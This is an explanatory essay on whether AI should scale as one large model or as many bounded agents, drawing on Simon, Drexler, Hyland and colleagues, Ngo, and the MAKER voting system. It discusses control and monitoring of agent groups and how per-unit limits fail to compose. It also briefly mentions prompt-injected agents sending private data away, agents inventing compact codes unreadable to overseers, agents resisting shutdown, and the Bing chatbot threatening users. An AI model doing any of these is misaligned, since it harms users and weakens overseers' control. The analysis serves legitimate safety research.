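# One large AI system or many small ones, and whether bounded parts stay safe together

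## What does it mean to scale AI as one system or as many units?

Developers can make an artificial intelligence (AI) system more capable in two broad ways. Monolithic scaling means making a single model larger, training it better or letting it run for longer. Modular scaling means combining separate units, each of which does part of the work, through defined interfaces, which are fixed rules about what one unit may pass to another. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) observe in *EMO* that companies typically train and serve a large language model as one unified entity. The modular route attracts some safety researchers because a small unit with a narrow job should be easier to inspect and restrict than a large general one. Whether those restrictions still hold once the units are joined is a separate and harder question.

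A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions, write code and follow instructions. An agent is a language model together with software that lets it act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. A multi-agent system has two or more agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. They might do this through a message, a call from one program to another, or a folder that both can write to. Many such systems have an orchestrator, the component that splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results.

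Suppose a bank wants a report on a company's finances. On the monolithic route, one large model finds news and company filings, extracts revenue and income, works out the trends and writes the report. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a modular route, in which an orchestrator has three helpers: a searcher that finds the news and filings, a document reader that extracts the figures, and an agent, here called the calculator, that runs code to analyse them. The orchestrator then summarises their results. The large model may also use a search engine and run code, but its route is still monolithic because a single model sees all the material and makes every choice.

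Venkatesh Rao used the phrase "monolithic scaling" for training ever larger models in ever larger data centres. He compared it to building a skyscraper out of brick, which works only up to a certain height. Beyond that the builder needs reinforced concrete, which in Rao's analogy stands for agents. His essay, written in the days of GPT-4, also predicted that single models would soon reach their technical limit. That prediction has held up poorly. Reid and colleagues describe a rapid rise in what agents can do since late 2024, and attribute much of it to better training of the models inside them.

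### Three meanings of "modular"

People call three quite different arrangements modular, and a claim that is true of one can easily be false of another.

The parts may lie inside a single trained model. In a mixture of experts, some layers of the network contain many small sub-networks, the "experts", and a router that chooses among them. The model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token *x* the router scores every expert, keeps the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

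*y* = Σ *gᵢ*(*x*) · *Eᵢ*(*x*), summed over the chosen experts,

where *Eᵢ*(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and *gᵢ*(*x*) is the weight that the router gives it. The attraction is economy. The largest model that Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, present has 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 13 billion of them on any one token.

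Despite their name, these experts each handle a range of largely unrelated things, with only a little more coherence than chance would give. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) examined one layer of the open model gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, they took the twenty features of the text that best predicted whether the router would choose it, and sorted the features into about fifty clusters by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all twenty features in one cluster. Twenty features picked at random would fall into about 16.6 clusters, and the experts' features fell into 11.3 on average.

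The experts also work less well apart from the whole. When Wang and colleagues kept only the quarter of an ordinary mixture of experts most relevant to a subject, the model's scores fell by about 10 percentage points. When they kept only an eighth, scores fell by about 15. They then trained a model in which all the tokens in a document draw on one shared pool of experts, and the same cuts lowered its scores by only about 1 point and 3 points. Experts have to be trained deliberately to be separable in this way, so an ordinary mixture of experts belongs on the monolithic side of the comparison.

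"Modular" can also describe several models or agents inside one product, under the control of one company. Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, offer a test for borderline cases. If one training process produced both the router and the experts, the result is a single model. If a separate router picks among models that developers trained independently, it is what they call a compound AI system. The line can move over time. AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, had one network for proposing moves and another for judging positions, and its successor AlphaGo Zero did both jobs with one network. (Their definition of a compound system is wide enough to include a lone model with a search tool, which counts as monolithic here.)

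Companies now sell products of this kind. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* documentation describes named agents that split a task, work in parallel, coordinate on a shared message board and have a verifier check their work. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes how swarms at the software company Cursor built the database program SQLite from scratch. The units in such swarms are mostly strong general models, so their results are evidence about combining agents, but only indirect evidence about combining weak or narrow ones.

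This arrangement is more common in some settings than in others. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, a 2026 review of the code of 70 agent projects, found that 30.0% could not create further agents, while 18.6% had an orchestrator with specialised workers. Many of the businesses that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 owned several agents, but few had connected them on purpose. Coding tools were the main exception.

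An open network of agents is another kind of modular system. Its agents belong to many companies and private users and interact over the internet, with no central authority. A company that runs every agent in a system can put a limit on each of them. Nobody can do that in an open network, and any argument that assumes every unit is bounded relies on a premise that nobody can verify. Tomašev and colleagues also think general intelligence might first appear in such a network, as a patchwork of lesser agents.

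### Copies, specialists and nested groups

Within a group, the units may be alike or different. Replication means running many copies of the same unit. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that software is easy to copy, which lets developers spread the huge cost of training over millions of running copies. If the bank wants reports on 300 companies, it can run 300 document readers side by side. A group of that size is now realistic. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists a limit of 100 sub-agents for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 300 for its successor, K2.6.

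Specialisation means combining units that differ. In the systems that *SwarmBench* (2026) covers, the orchestrator creates sub-agents during the work and can give each its own role, tools and underlying model. In practice, specialisation is often mixed with copying. For example, a searcher, a reader and a calculator may all run on the same language model with different instructions and tools. Any flaw that training left in the model is then present in all three, which an organisation chart of the system would not show.

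The word "fractal" has no agreed technical meaning in this debate. In mathematics, a fractal is a shape whose pattern recurs at smaller and smaller scales in a measurable way. In *FRACTAL*, Dan and Taliyan (2026) say they use the word as a metaphor for self-similarity and do not claim a measured property. Every node in their design is a team with the same five components: an orchestrator, a panel of three to five agents with differing outlooks, a record of established facts, a decision maker and a read-only observer. A team can create child teams of identical form, and each child receives a written contract but none of the parent's discussion. Dan and Taliyan work out how many messages such a design would need and leave testing its performance to later work.

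Fractal scaling here means modular scaling in which the same pattern of delegation repeats at every level, so a unit may itself be a group of units. For example, the bank's document reader might be an orchestrator with three readers under it, one for each year of filings, and each of those might divide its filing by chapter. Researchers have built working versions. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), each sub-agent receives only its own piece of the task but has the same tools as its parent and the same power to create further agents. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) combined replication with nesting by training a model to hand subtasks to new copies of itself. In tests, the chain of delegation ran up to ten levels deep.

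Nesting multiplies units quickly. If every agent creates three others, the fourth level below the top has 81 agents and the whole tree has 121. Nesting also needs a stopping rule. *LCM* (2026) explains that an agent may hand its entire task to a sub-agent with the same instructions, which may do the same, and so on without any of them doing the work. To prevent this, *LCM* requires each level to take on strictly less than the level above. Gandhi and colleagues instead cap the depth of the tree and the number of steps each copy may take.

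### What it means for a unit to be bounded

Every real machine has limits, so "bounded" needs a precise definition. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues call an agent bounded with respect to a set of goals when some constraint on its information, design, resources or possible actions keeps it from attaining all of them perfectly, or from pursuing them without giving something up. A bounded agent can be narrow without being weak. For example, a pocket calculator can't prove theorems, but it does the sums it supports as well as anything could.

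Their example of two chess players shows that agents with the same goal can have quite different limits. One stores positions it has met before, with the most successful move from each, and plays by looking up the position on the board. The other is a chess engine, which tries out continuations from the current position and picks the move that seems to lead somewhere good. More memory improves the look-up player because it can store more positions, but extra computation at the moment of choice does not help it. The engine benefits from more computation, which lets it search deeper, but not from more stored games. Anyone who wants to restrain an agent therefore has to know which resource its skill depends on, since a cap on thinking time would not weaken the look-up player.

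Developers can place bounds of at least six kinds on the units in the financial report.

| Bound on | Example in the financial report |
|---|---|
| Information | The calculator receives the figures but not the client's name |
| Actions | The searcher can open web pages but cannot send email |
| Memory | The reader keeps nothing from one filing to the next |
| Compute | The calculator has a fixed budget of processing steps |
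| Time | The searcher must return its results within five minutes |
| Goals | The reader has the sole task of extracting stated figures |

Several of these are already ordinary practice. *Inside the Scaffold*, a 2026 survey of the source code of coding agents, found that OpenCode gives each type of sub-agent its own tool permissions, and that Google's Gemini CLI gives a sub-agent a turn limit and a deadline. Hyland and colleagues call such barriers hard constraints. Soft constraints, like a penalty for using too much computation, make an action less attractive but still possible. Goals are harder to enforce than the other entries in the table. Software outside the model can block an email or enforce a deadline, but an instruction to extract figures and do nothing else works only as far as the model follows it.

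Under Hyland and colleagues' definition, even the largest current model is bounded with respect to some goals, since there are things it cannot do. Their proposal is distinctive because it calls for units that are bounded in a stricter sense, with deliberate limits on what they can see, do, remember or spend. They apply this requirement to the orchestrator as well. An orchestrator with every document, every tool and full general ability would amount to a single large system with helpers.

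### Adding up, emergence and the central question

Some properties of a group are totals of what its members do. If one reader gets through 40 pages a minute, three readers with separate piles get through 120, which you could predict from testing one reader. A total can still matter a great deal. A small website may be unable to handle 300 requests a second, even if each request is harmless on its own, but the group is only doing more of what each member already did.

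An emergent capability is something the group can do through interaction that no member can do alone. The searcher cannot analyse trends and the calculator cannot find filings, but together with the reader and the orchestrator they produce a financial analysis. Emergent capabilities can be planned, and the bank built the group to have this one. They become a worry when nobody intended them. Hammond and colleagues use "emergent agency" for cases in which innocuous systems, once combined, show goals or capabilities of a different kind from those of the parts.

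Tests of a group's members therefore cannot establish whether the group is safe. Reid and colleagues conclude that individually safe agents "do not necessarily compose into a safe system". Units are composed when they are joined so that the output or action of one can affect another. This conclusion leaves open which assurances about the units still hold for the whole. A limit *L* is a compositional property if, whenever it holds for every one of the units *u₁*, …, *uₙ*, it also holds for the whole *W* that they form.

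Whether a limit on each of the bank's agents also holds for the group depends on the kind of limit. If no agent has a channel to the outside world, the group has none either, because the links between agents lead only to other agents. If each of the four agents may spend at most $10, the group can spend up to $40. But if the orchestrator can create new agents at will, each with its own $10, the group has no spending limit. Other limits restrict combinations. Hyland and colleagues warn against giving one agent private data, untrusted web content and a free channel to the outside, since text planted on a web page could then lead the agent to send the data away. The bank could comply by letting only the reader see private files and only the searcher use the web. But if the reader can pass text to the searcher, the group has all three ingredients even though each agent obeys the rule.

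## Why would many bounded units be safer than one large system?

The case for separable parts is much older than the debate about AI. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962), an economist and a founder of AI research, tried to explain why so many complex things, from living cells to companies, consist of parts that themselves consist of parts. The essay is about how quickly complex systems can form and how well people can analyse them, and it does not discuss safety. Its two main ideas still recur in the later proposals for bounded AI, namely that a finished part can survive trouble elsewhere and that people can study weakly linked parts one at a time.

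### Watches, safes and rooms

Simon imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger piece, and joins ten of the larger pieces into a watch. When the phone rings, he loses only the assembly he is working on.

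Suppose that there is a chance *p* of an interruption each time either man adds a part. The chance of adding *n* parts in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, then

Tempus completes a watch with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 4 times in 100,000 tries;

Hora completes a subassembly with probability 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90, or about 9 times in 10.

Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), but he still finishes far sooner. The average number of steps needed to get *n* in a row without interruption is ((1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1)/*p*. Per watch, that comes to about 2.3 million steps for Tempus and about 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of roughly 2,000. Simon's quick estimate of 4,000 is too high because it counts five parts' worth of work for every attempt Hora makes, when a successful attempt takes ten.

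Hora's advantage comes entirely from his finished subassemblies staying together when he is interrupted. If they also fell apart at every phone call, he would do slightly worse than Tempus, because he would make 1,110 joins instead of 1,000.

Simon's example of a safe is closer to the problem of testing. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If a defect makes each dial click at its correct setting, the thief can solve the dials separately in about 500 attempts. Someone who tests AI units one by one hopes for a similar signal that a unit is right whatever the other units do. There can be no such signal if the right behaviour for one unit depends on what all the others do.

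How separate do the parts have to be? Simon calls a system nearly decomposable when the links within each part are strong and the links between parts are weak but not zero. He describes a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between the rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If *Tᵢ* is the temperature of cubicle *i*, heat moves according to

d*Tᵢ*/d*t* = Σ *rᵢⱼ* (*Tⱼ* − *Tᵢ*), summed over the other cubicles *j*,

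where *rᵢⱼ* is large across a partition, small across a room wall, and zero for cubicles that do not touch.

Suppose two rooms have two cubicles each, and every cubicle touches one in the other room. If *r* is 1 per hour across a partition and 0.01 per hour across the wall, a temperature difference within a room halves in about 21 minutes, while a difference between the rooms takes about 35 hours to halve. Over an hour or two, each room behaves almost as if the other did not exist. Over several days, each room responds only to the other's average temperature. Simon states both results as general properties of nearly decomposable systems.

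Near-independence in the short run would let a developer test an AI unit by itself. But over the long run the units can still affect each other, just as the two rooms eventually reach the same temperature. An hour-long test can therefore miss an influence that builds up over weeks.

Simon also notes that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature but extremely rare among all imaginable systems. The economy mostly fits the pattern, but consumption is strongly linked to most of the other sectors. A folder that every agent can write to might create similarly strong links in an AI system. Dividing a system into separate agents does not make it nearly decomposable unless its designers also keep the links between the agents weak.

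### Services with fixed limits

Much of the writing on AI risk in the 2010s was about a single agent with artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do nearly every intellectual task at least as well as people can. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a modular alternative called Comprehensive AI Services, a growing collection of services that would each deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Together, the services could eventually do any task people want done. One of them would develop new services, so AI could keep improving without any system rewriting itself.

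Translation is Drexler's leading example. A translation service takes in a text, returns another text and stops. It may need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and human psychology, but it does not need long-term plans. A standard worry about advanced agents is that almost any open-ended goal gives them reasons to gather resources and to prevent people from switching them off. A service that has to finish in a few seconds on a fixed budget would do its job worse if it put effort into either.

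Drexler also argues that strong optimisation can make a system narrower. Suppose that developers look for the system *s* with the highest value of

*V*(*s*) − *λR*(*s*) − *μE*(*s*),

where *V* measures success at a bounded task, *R* the resources used and *E* the unintended effects on people, while *λ* and *μ* set how heavily the two costs count. (The notation is added here; Drexler gives the argument in words.) An ability that adds nothing to *V* but costs something to keep lowers the total, so the search removes it. In the same way, engineers who optimise a racing car will not produce a vehicle that can carry a busload of passengers. The argument fails if the extra ability costs almost nothing, or if general ability turns out to be the cheapest way to do well at the narrow task.

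Drexler expects neural networks to stay opaque, so his plan puts controls at the boundaries of each service and doesn't require anyone to understand its inside. A service cannot use or pass on information that was absent from both its training and its inputs, whatever code it uses to communicate. So if the bank never gives its calculator the client's name, no other agent can get the name from the calculator. Another agent that has the name may still reveal it.

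People could also watch which services a system uses. A system that organises food production would have ordinary reasons to use cooking and delivery services, but a request for help making nerve poisons to put in food should raise an alarm.

Drexler never presented the plan as a complete solution. In a section of the report titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks", he lists risks including helping malicious people and making dangerous agents easier to build. He also thought further study was needed on the conditions under which a set of services might start to behave like a single agent.

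### Predictable limits and temporary assembly

A service assigned a narrow job can still have abilities that nobody knows about. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from the AI safety company Conjecture, tries to address this problem. It aims to build systems whose limits people can predict, and leaves for later the harder goal of an AGI that people can trust without supervision. Conjecture calls computation that works without anyone understanding how "Magic". Developers usually give systems new abilities by adding more of it. Conjecture would instead combine simpler systems, use as little Magic as possible, and record where it remains.

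The finished system should reason roughly as people do, so that it is good at chess, for example, for the same reasons people are. Conjecture proposes testing this by replacing the people in any arrangement with the new systems. If the arrangement then behaves very differently, the developers have not built the intended kind of system. Existing laws and institutions already work fairly well for beings of human ability, and Conjecture hopes they would work for these systems too.

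That hope applies better to a single unit than to a group. Institutions also rely on people being few, slow and costly to train, and software that anyone can copy is none of these. A thousand units, each within the human range of ability, might together do things that no human office could. The limits could also be easy to remove. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, has said that making such a system superhuman would probably be straightforward, and that the safety argument would then fail. Conjecture concedes that the approach is slower and does not prevent misuse. It also published few technical details, so outsiders had little to test.

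Another proposal limits how long the parts stay together. It draws on *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their many parts interact in ways operators cannot easily follow, and they are tightly coupled, meaning a change in one part quickly affects the next and leaves little time to step in. Factories that make nuclear fuel reduce the danger by keeping little enriched uranium on site and bringing it together only when they need it. Developers could likewise assemble an AI system from modules for one task and take it apart afterwards.

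Simple ways of bounding an AI system already exist. When the first Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, because such behavior tended to appear in long ones. Developers can also attach a small set of trained adjustments to a model for one kind of task and remove them when the task is done. A more drastic version would retrain part of the model between stages of a project. The idea is that a harmful plan usually takes many steps, with waits in between, and a system that no longer exists can't carry out the remaining steps.

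But someone has to hand the half-finished project to the next version, and a plan could survive in the project's notes. Temporary assembly therefore works only if people also control what passes from one assembly to the next. Perrow's analysis also gives a reason for caution about modules in general. In his account, a system is hard to control when it has many interactions that its operators cannot follow, and splitting one model into fifty agents that message each other may well add more of them.

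### When the parts are agents

Hyland and colleagues present their position as close to Drexler's. The one large difference is that Drexler treated agents as optional, while their units can plan, negotiate and respond to incentives. They accept agents because agents are already widely used, and because using them allows methods that people have developed for governing one another, such as contracts, auctions, voting and reputation. Using agents also brings in familiar human problems, including collusion and participants who invent many false identities.

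Their safety argument starts from abilities. Suppose that one can rate a system on several scales, such as coding, planning and persuasion. A task needs at least level *tₖ* on scale *k*, and any level above *sₖ* would make unsafe behaviour possible during that task. A system with levels *cₖ* can then do the task safely when

*tₖ* ≤ *cₖ* ≤ *sₖ* on every scale *k*.

A general model needs, on every scale, the level required by its most demanding task on that scale. If it writes software that needs coding at level 8 and advertisements that need persuasion at level 6, it also has level 6 persuasion when writing software, where the safe limit might be 3. A company with separate specialists could leave the persuasive one out of the software job. In this argument, the advantage comes from choosing which units to connect for each job, much as in temporary assembly. A group with every specialist permanently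 connected would be as broad as the general model.

Hyland and colleagues caution that abilities may combine in ways their picture does not capture, and that modest amounts of several abilities may be enough for harm even when none exceeds its limit. In that case, checking each ability separately cannot establish safety. They list a theory of how abilities combine among the things their approach still needs.

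When a useful ability is also dangerous, they propose dividing the harmful act among units. One unit may know something without having the authority to act on it, or propose an action that a different unit must approve. They also want every unit to have a contract that fixes its inputs, outputs, tools, data, budget and required records. A tester can then check the unit against its contract, which is a smaller job than checking a general model against everything it might do. If something goes wrong, the records should show which unit or channel was responsible. Small subtasks are also easier to check and correct. MAKER's designers, whose system divides long tasks into very small steps, make a similar claim about safety.

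They acknowledge that emergent behaviour may make a group harder to predict than one model, but reply that people can read messages and logs more easily than the internal workings of a large model. The group might be "less mechanistically transparent but more governable", provided that the agents communicate only through channels that people can read and monitor. They also accept that some work, such as open-ended research, needs general ability. They would send such work to general agents or to people, and withhold that ability from units that do not need it. They would divide the orchestrator's job among several agents where necessary, to keep it from becoming a new monolith.

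These replies are reasonable but theoretical. Hyland and colleagues offer a position and a research programme, but do not test a bounded group against a single model of equal ability. They say bounded groups would move the risks into areas where people have more experience, but do not claim the risks would disappear.

### What each claim needs from the links

The proposals bundle together at least five separate claims, and each of them depends on a different fact about how the units are joined.

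| Claim about the units | What must be true of the links |
|---|---|
| Narrow scope: a unit with one job has fewer behaviours to test | The unit cannot use a link to borrow another unit's powers |
| Inspection: people can see what the units are doing | All influence passes through visible channels, in messages that mean what they appear to mean |
| Isolation of faults: a bad unit spoils only its own work | Units that receive bad output can detect it or do without it |
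| Replacement: people can swap out one bad unit | The other units rely only on its documented behaviour |
| Fewer harmful skills: no unit can carry out a whole harmful act | No chain of permitted messages brings the skills together |

The safety of many small units can depend heavily on whether a fault in one spreads to the others. Suppose that any unit, large or small, has a 1% chance of a fault on a given job. If one large unit does everything, the whole job fails 1 time in 100. If 100 independent units share the job equally, the chance that at least one has a fault is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If each fault stays where it began, the average loss is still 1% of the work, but losing the whole job is almost impossible. If any fault spreads to every unit, the whole job fails about 63 times in 100, and each small unit would need a fault rate of about 1 in 10,000 to match the large one.

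A narrow unit should have fewer faults than a general one, but that alone may not make a group of them safe. Hyland and colleagues describe how one agent's misaligned output can enter another agent's context, bias that agent and set off further failures. They also stress that redundancy helps only to the extent that units fail independently, and units trained on the same data may not.

Limiting the length of messages is an obvious way to make them easier to inspect, but a tight limit also rewards agents for packing more into each one. A reviewer may then have fewer words to check but find them harder to understand. Hyland and colleagues list preventing compact codes that people cannot read as an open problem.

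Parts are easy to replace in Simon's watch because any sound subassembly of the right kind will fit. But trained units can adapt to one another's behavior, so a new document reader that meets the written specification might still disrupt a calculator that had come to depend on a quirk of the old reader.

### Early objections

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the plan with Drexler several times, set out the main objection to it in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. His example was writing the comments themselves, which required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the essay.

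Ngo objected to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module in an AGI does and how it connects to the others, but did not deny that an AGI might have modules. Systems that learned their own internal structure were already beating systems with structures people had designed. Without that requirement, though, calling a module a "service" offers no protection. One could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and a machine built like a brain would still carry all the usual risks of a single agent.

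Some component must also choose and combine the services, and Ngo doubted that a component with such a broad job could stay bounded. Ngo expected Drexler to reply that this overseer would itself consist of bounded services. They would then disagree about how well such a divided overseer could compete, which experiments could partly answer.

Ngo and Drexler were closer on other points. Ngo thought it plausible that AI services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI, and that a system of services would be much less likely than a unified agent to cause a catastrophe. Ngo also feared that companies would remove people from decision-making once their advice no longer helped, and then give the combined system a goal like maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other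 threats.

Drexler reviewed the 2019 report after the release of GPT-4 and still thought its overall picture was sound. But he admitted that he had expected specialised services to come from specialised systems, whereas a single large language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He saw an advantage in this, since developers can adapt a general model to a narrow role with instructions or extra training. He also conceded that general agents now looked easier to build than the report had suggested, and were likely to appear even though services had reduced the need for them. He still thought a powerful unitary agent was riskier than an equally capable organisation of agents with focused tasks.

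That concession weakens one of the 2019 report's arguments more than Drexler's review acknowledges. The report predicted that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, because optimisation would remove the unused skill. But a general model used as a translator keeps its other skills, and is narrow because of its instructions and the software around it. The argument about boundaries holds up better, because a model still cannot reveal a client's name it never received.

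*AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) considers a group of generally intelligent members, perhaps copies of one trained AGI. Such a group might be easier to understand than a single AGI of equal ability, because its members have to put information into a shared language, though they could also exchange data too quickly for anyone to follow. The group could reorganise itself more easily, since changing the rules for working together is simpler than redesigning a mind. Correcting it by further training could be harder, because if one member begins to learn a better method and this disrupts the others, the group's score falls and training then discourages the new method.

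If the members of a collective have different aims, they might restrain one another, or competition among them might push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour. Ngo concluded that much depends on how the members are trained, and that it was unclear whether a group or a single system would be safer given the same kind of training. Most agent products now on sale are built from strong general models, so they are more like these collectives than like Drexler's services.

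## How can many weak units do what one cannot?

Drexler imagined narrow services that each do one small job and stop, and at least one working system now comes close. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, which gives each step of a long task to a separate call of a small language model. MAKER relies on replication, because all its units are copies of the same model with the same instructions.

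MAKER addresses the way small errors add up over a long task, as interruptions did for Simon's watchmaker Tempus. If a unit gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing a million steps without a mistake is 0.99 to the power of a million, a decimal with more than 4,300 zeros after the point.

The test task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

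### Splitting, voting and discarding

MAKER first splits the task into the smallest steps it can. Each unit receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns one move and the new position. An ordinary program passes these to the next unit. The units have no tools and remember nothing from earlier steps, so they are bounded in information, actions and memory, although they run a general-purpose model.

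The second part is voting. The program puts the same question to the model repeatedly until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each vote is right with probability *p* and, as a worst case, that all the wrong votes agree with one another. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap the right votes with the wrong ones. The wrong answer wins the swapped sequence. The original has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one. This is true of every such pair, so voting raises the odds of a right answer to the power *k*. The chance of getting all *s* steps right is therefore

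(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

For *p* = 0.99 and a million steps, the formula gives the following results.

| Lead needed, *k* | Odds of a right answer on one step | Average votes per step | Chance that all million steps are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 99 to 1 | 1.0 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | 2.0 | Less than 1 in 10⁴⁴ |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 3.1 | 36% |
| 4 | About 96 million to 1 | 4.1 | 99% |

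Raising the required lead by one vote at each step turns probable failure into near-certain success. Each additional vote allows a task about 99 times longer with the same chance of success, and with a lead of *k* = 5, a task of a billion steps would succeed about 90% of the time. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*, and the total number of calls grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. Votes on the same step can run in parallel, so the waiting time need only grow in proportion to *s*.

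The calculation also shows why the steps are so small. If each unit had to produce a block of 1,000 moves, it would get them all right only about once in 23,000 tries, so voting on whole blocks would take far too many tries.

The third part is to discard suspicious answers, meaning any that are too long or in the wrong format, before MAKER counts them as votes. Meyerson and colleagues found that short responses were wrong roughly 1 time in 1,000, while those longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 1 time in 10. In one long response, the model misread the position, found three legal moves instead of one, and repeated itself until it ran out of space. Discarding badly formatted answers instead of repairing them also reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

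### A million moves without an error

For the main experiment, Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves. They first measured several models' error rates on a sample of steps and used the formula to estimate what the full run would cost with each model. The more advanced reasoning models were not much more accurate on a single step and cost more to run, so they chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from OpenAI. With *k* = 3, MAKER made every move correctly. This fits the formula, which gives a 35% chance of success for *k* = 2 and 99.9% for *k* = 3 at an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

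Step 10,241 was by far the hardest and took 18 rounds of voting before the right answer won. The wrong answers came from reading the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so that the bottom disk seemed to be on top. The formula assumes that the model's chance of a mistake is the same at every step, but that chance clearly varied.

The result shows that copies of a weak model can carry out an extremely long procedure, but not that they can work out the procedure themselves. The instructions contained a complete strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn and, on the turns in between, to make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately tested only whether the models could carry out an idea, not whether they could come up with one. People had also decided in advance what counted as a step.

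Each step also had exactly one right answer, which a short program could check, so the researchers could measure the error rate beforehand and MAKER could count votes by exact match. Many tasks lack this property. For example, two correct programs can look quite different, so an exact match would not count them as votes for the same answer. In *DIANOIA* (2026), voting among five attempts improved results by only 2.0 percentage points on a set of programming problems and 0.5 points on a test of calling software functions.

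Voting also lowers accuracy on steps where the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If *p* is 0.4 and the wrong votes agree, the final answer is right 40% of the time without voting, 23% with *k* = 3, and 2% with *k* = 10.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found this problem in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where *n* red and *n* blue pieces have to change places along a row with one empty cell. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, they supplied the best strategy and gave each step to a separate call. OpenAI's o4-mini failed beyond *n* = 11, or 143 moves, whereas MAKER had completed more than a million moves in the other puzzle. On a few hard steps the model was wrong more than half the time, typically because it lost one piece when copying out a long row of identical ones. Copies that share a weakness like this can all vote for the same mistake.

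Their remedy was to have each copy work out eight moves in a row, rather than one, wherever the copies disagreed about a step. The vote then combined several overlapping stretches. With this change, o4-mini solved the puzzle at *n* = 13 (195 moves) in 76% of runs, using nearly five times as many tokens as voting on single steps. The smallest possible unit was therefore not the most reliable, which matters to anyone who wants to keep units small for safety.

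*MAKER*'s success also fits a broader theory of agent networks. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) shows how local checks can keep errors close to zero even in very long chains. But the theory models a failure as a missing answer and does not cover agents that are confidently wrong.

### Single models since 2025

Meyerson and colleagues call their result a "multi-agent advantage", by which they mean solving a problem that no single-agent system could. The claim was about 2025 models that had to write out every move themselves. Those models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

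The claim never applied to a single agent that can run code. Pushkin and Abbé point out that the same models could write a short program that prints the whole solution. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say they chose the puzzle to study long chains of model calls, not because it needed a new solution.

Later work has also changed the explanation for the failures. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit procedure for the puzzle and asked for the first moves of a ten-disk solution. Accuracy fell with length as expected if small random errors were accumulating, with no sign of a sudden breakdown in reasoning. If so, a single model can get further by making fewer errors per step, without any voting. However, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, describes a sharp collapse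 once a solution becomes too long for a model to keep track of.

Newer models may also gain less from very fine splitting. Pushkin and Abbé found that GPT-5.2 did better on the harder versions of Checkers Jumping when it could make any number of moves before restarting than when every move went to a fresh call. In the simple model in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), splitting a task improves accuracy only when a long context reduces it more than the handoffs do.

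### Units that also do the splitting

In MAKER's main experiment, people split the task and the units did the pieces, but in the fractal form the units also split tasks. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes an idealised version of this. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he too had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano calls this arrangement HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offers it as a precise definition of what a person would conclude after a great deal of careful thought.

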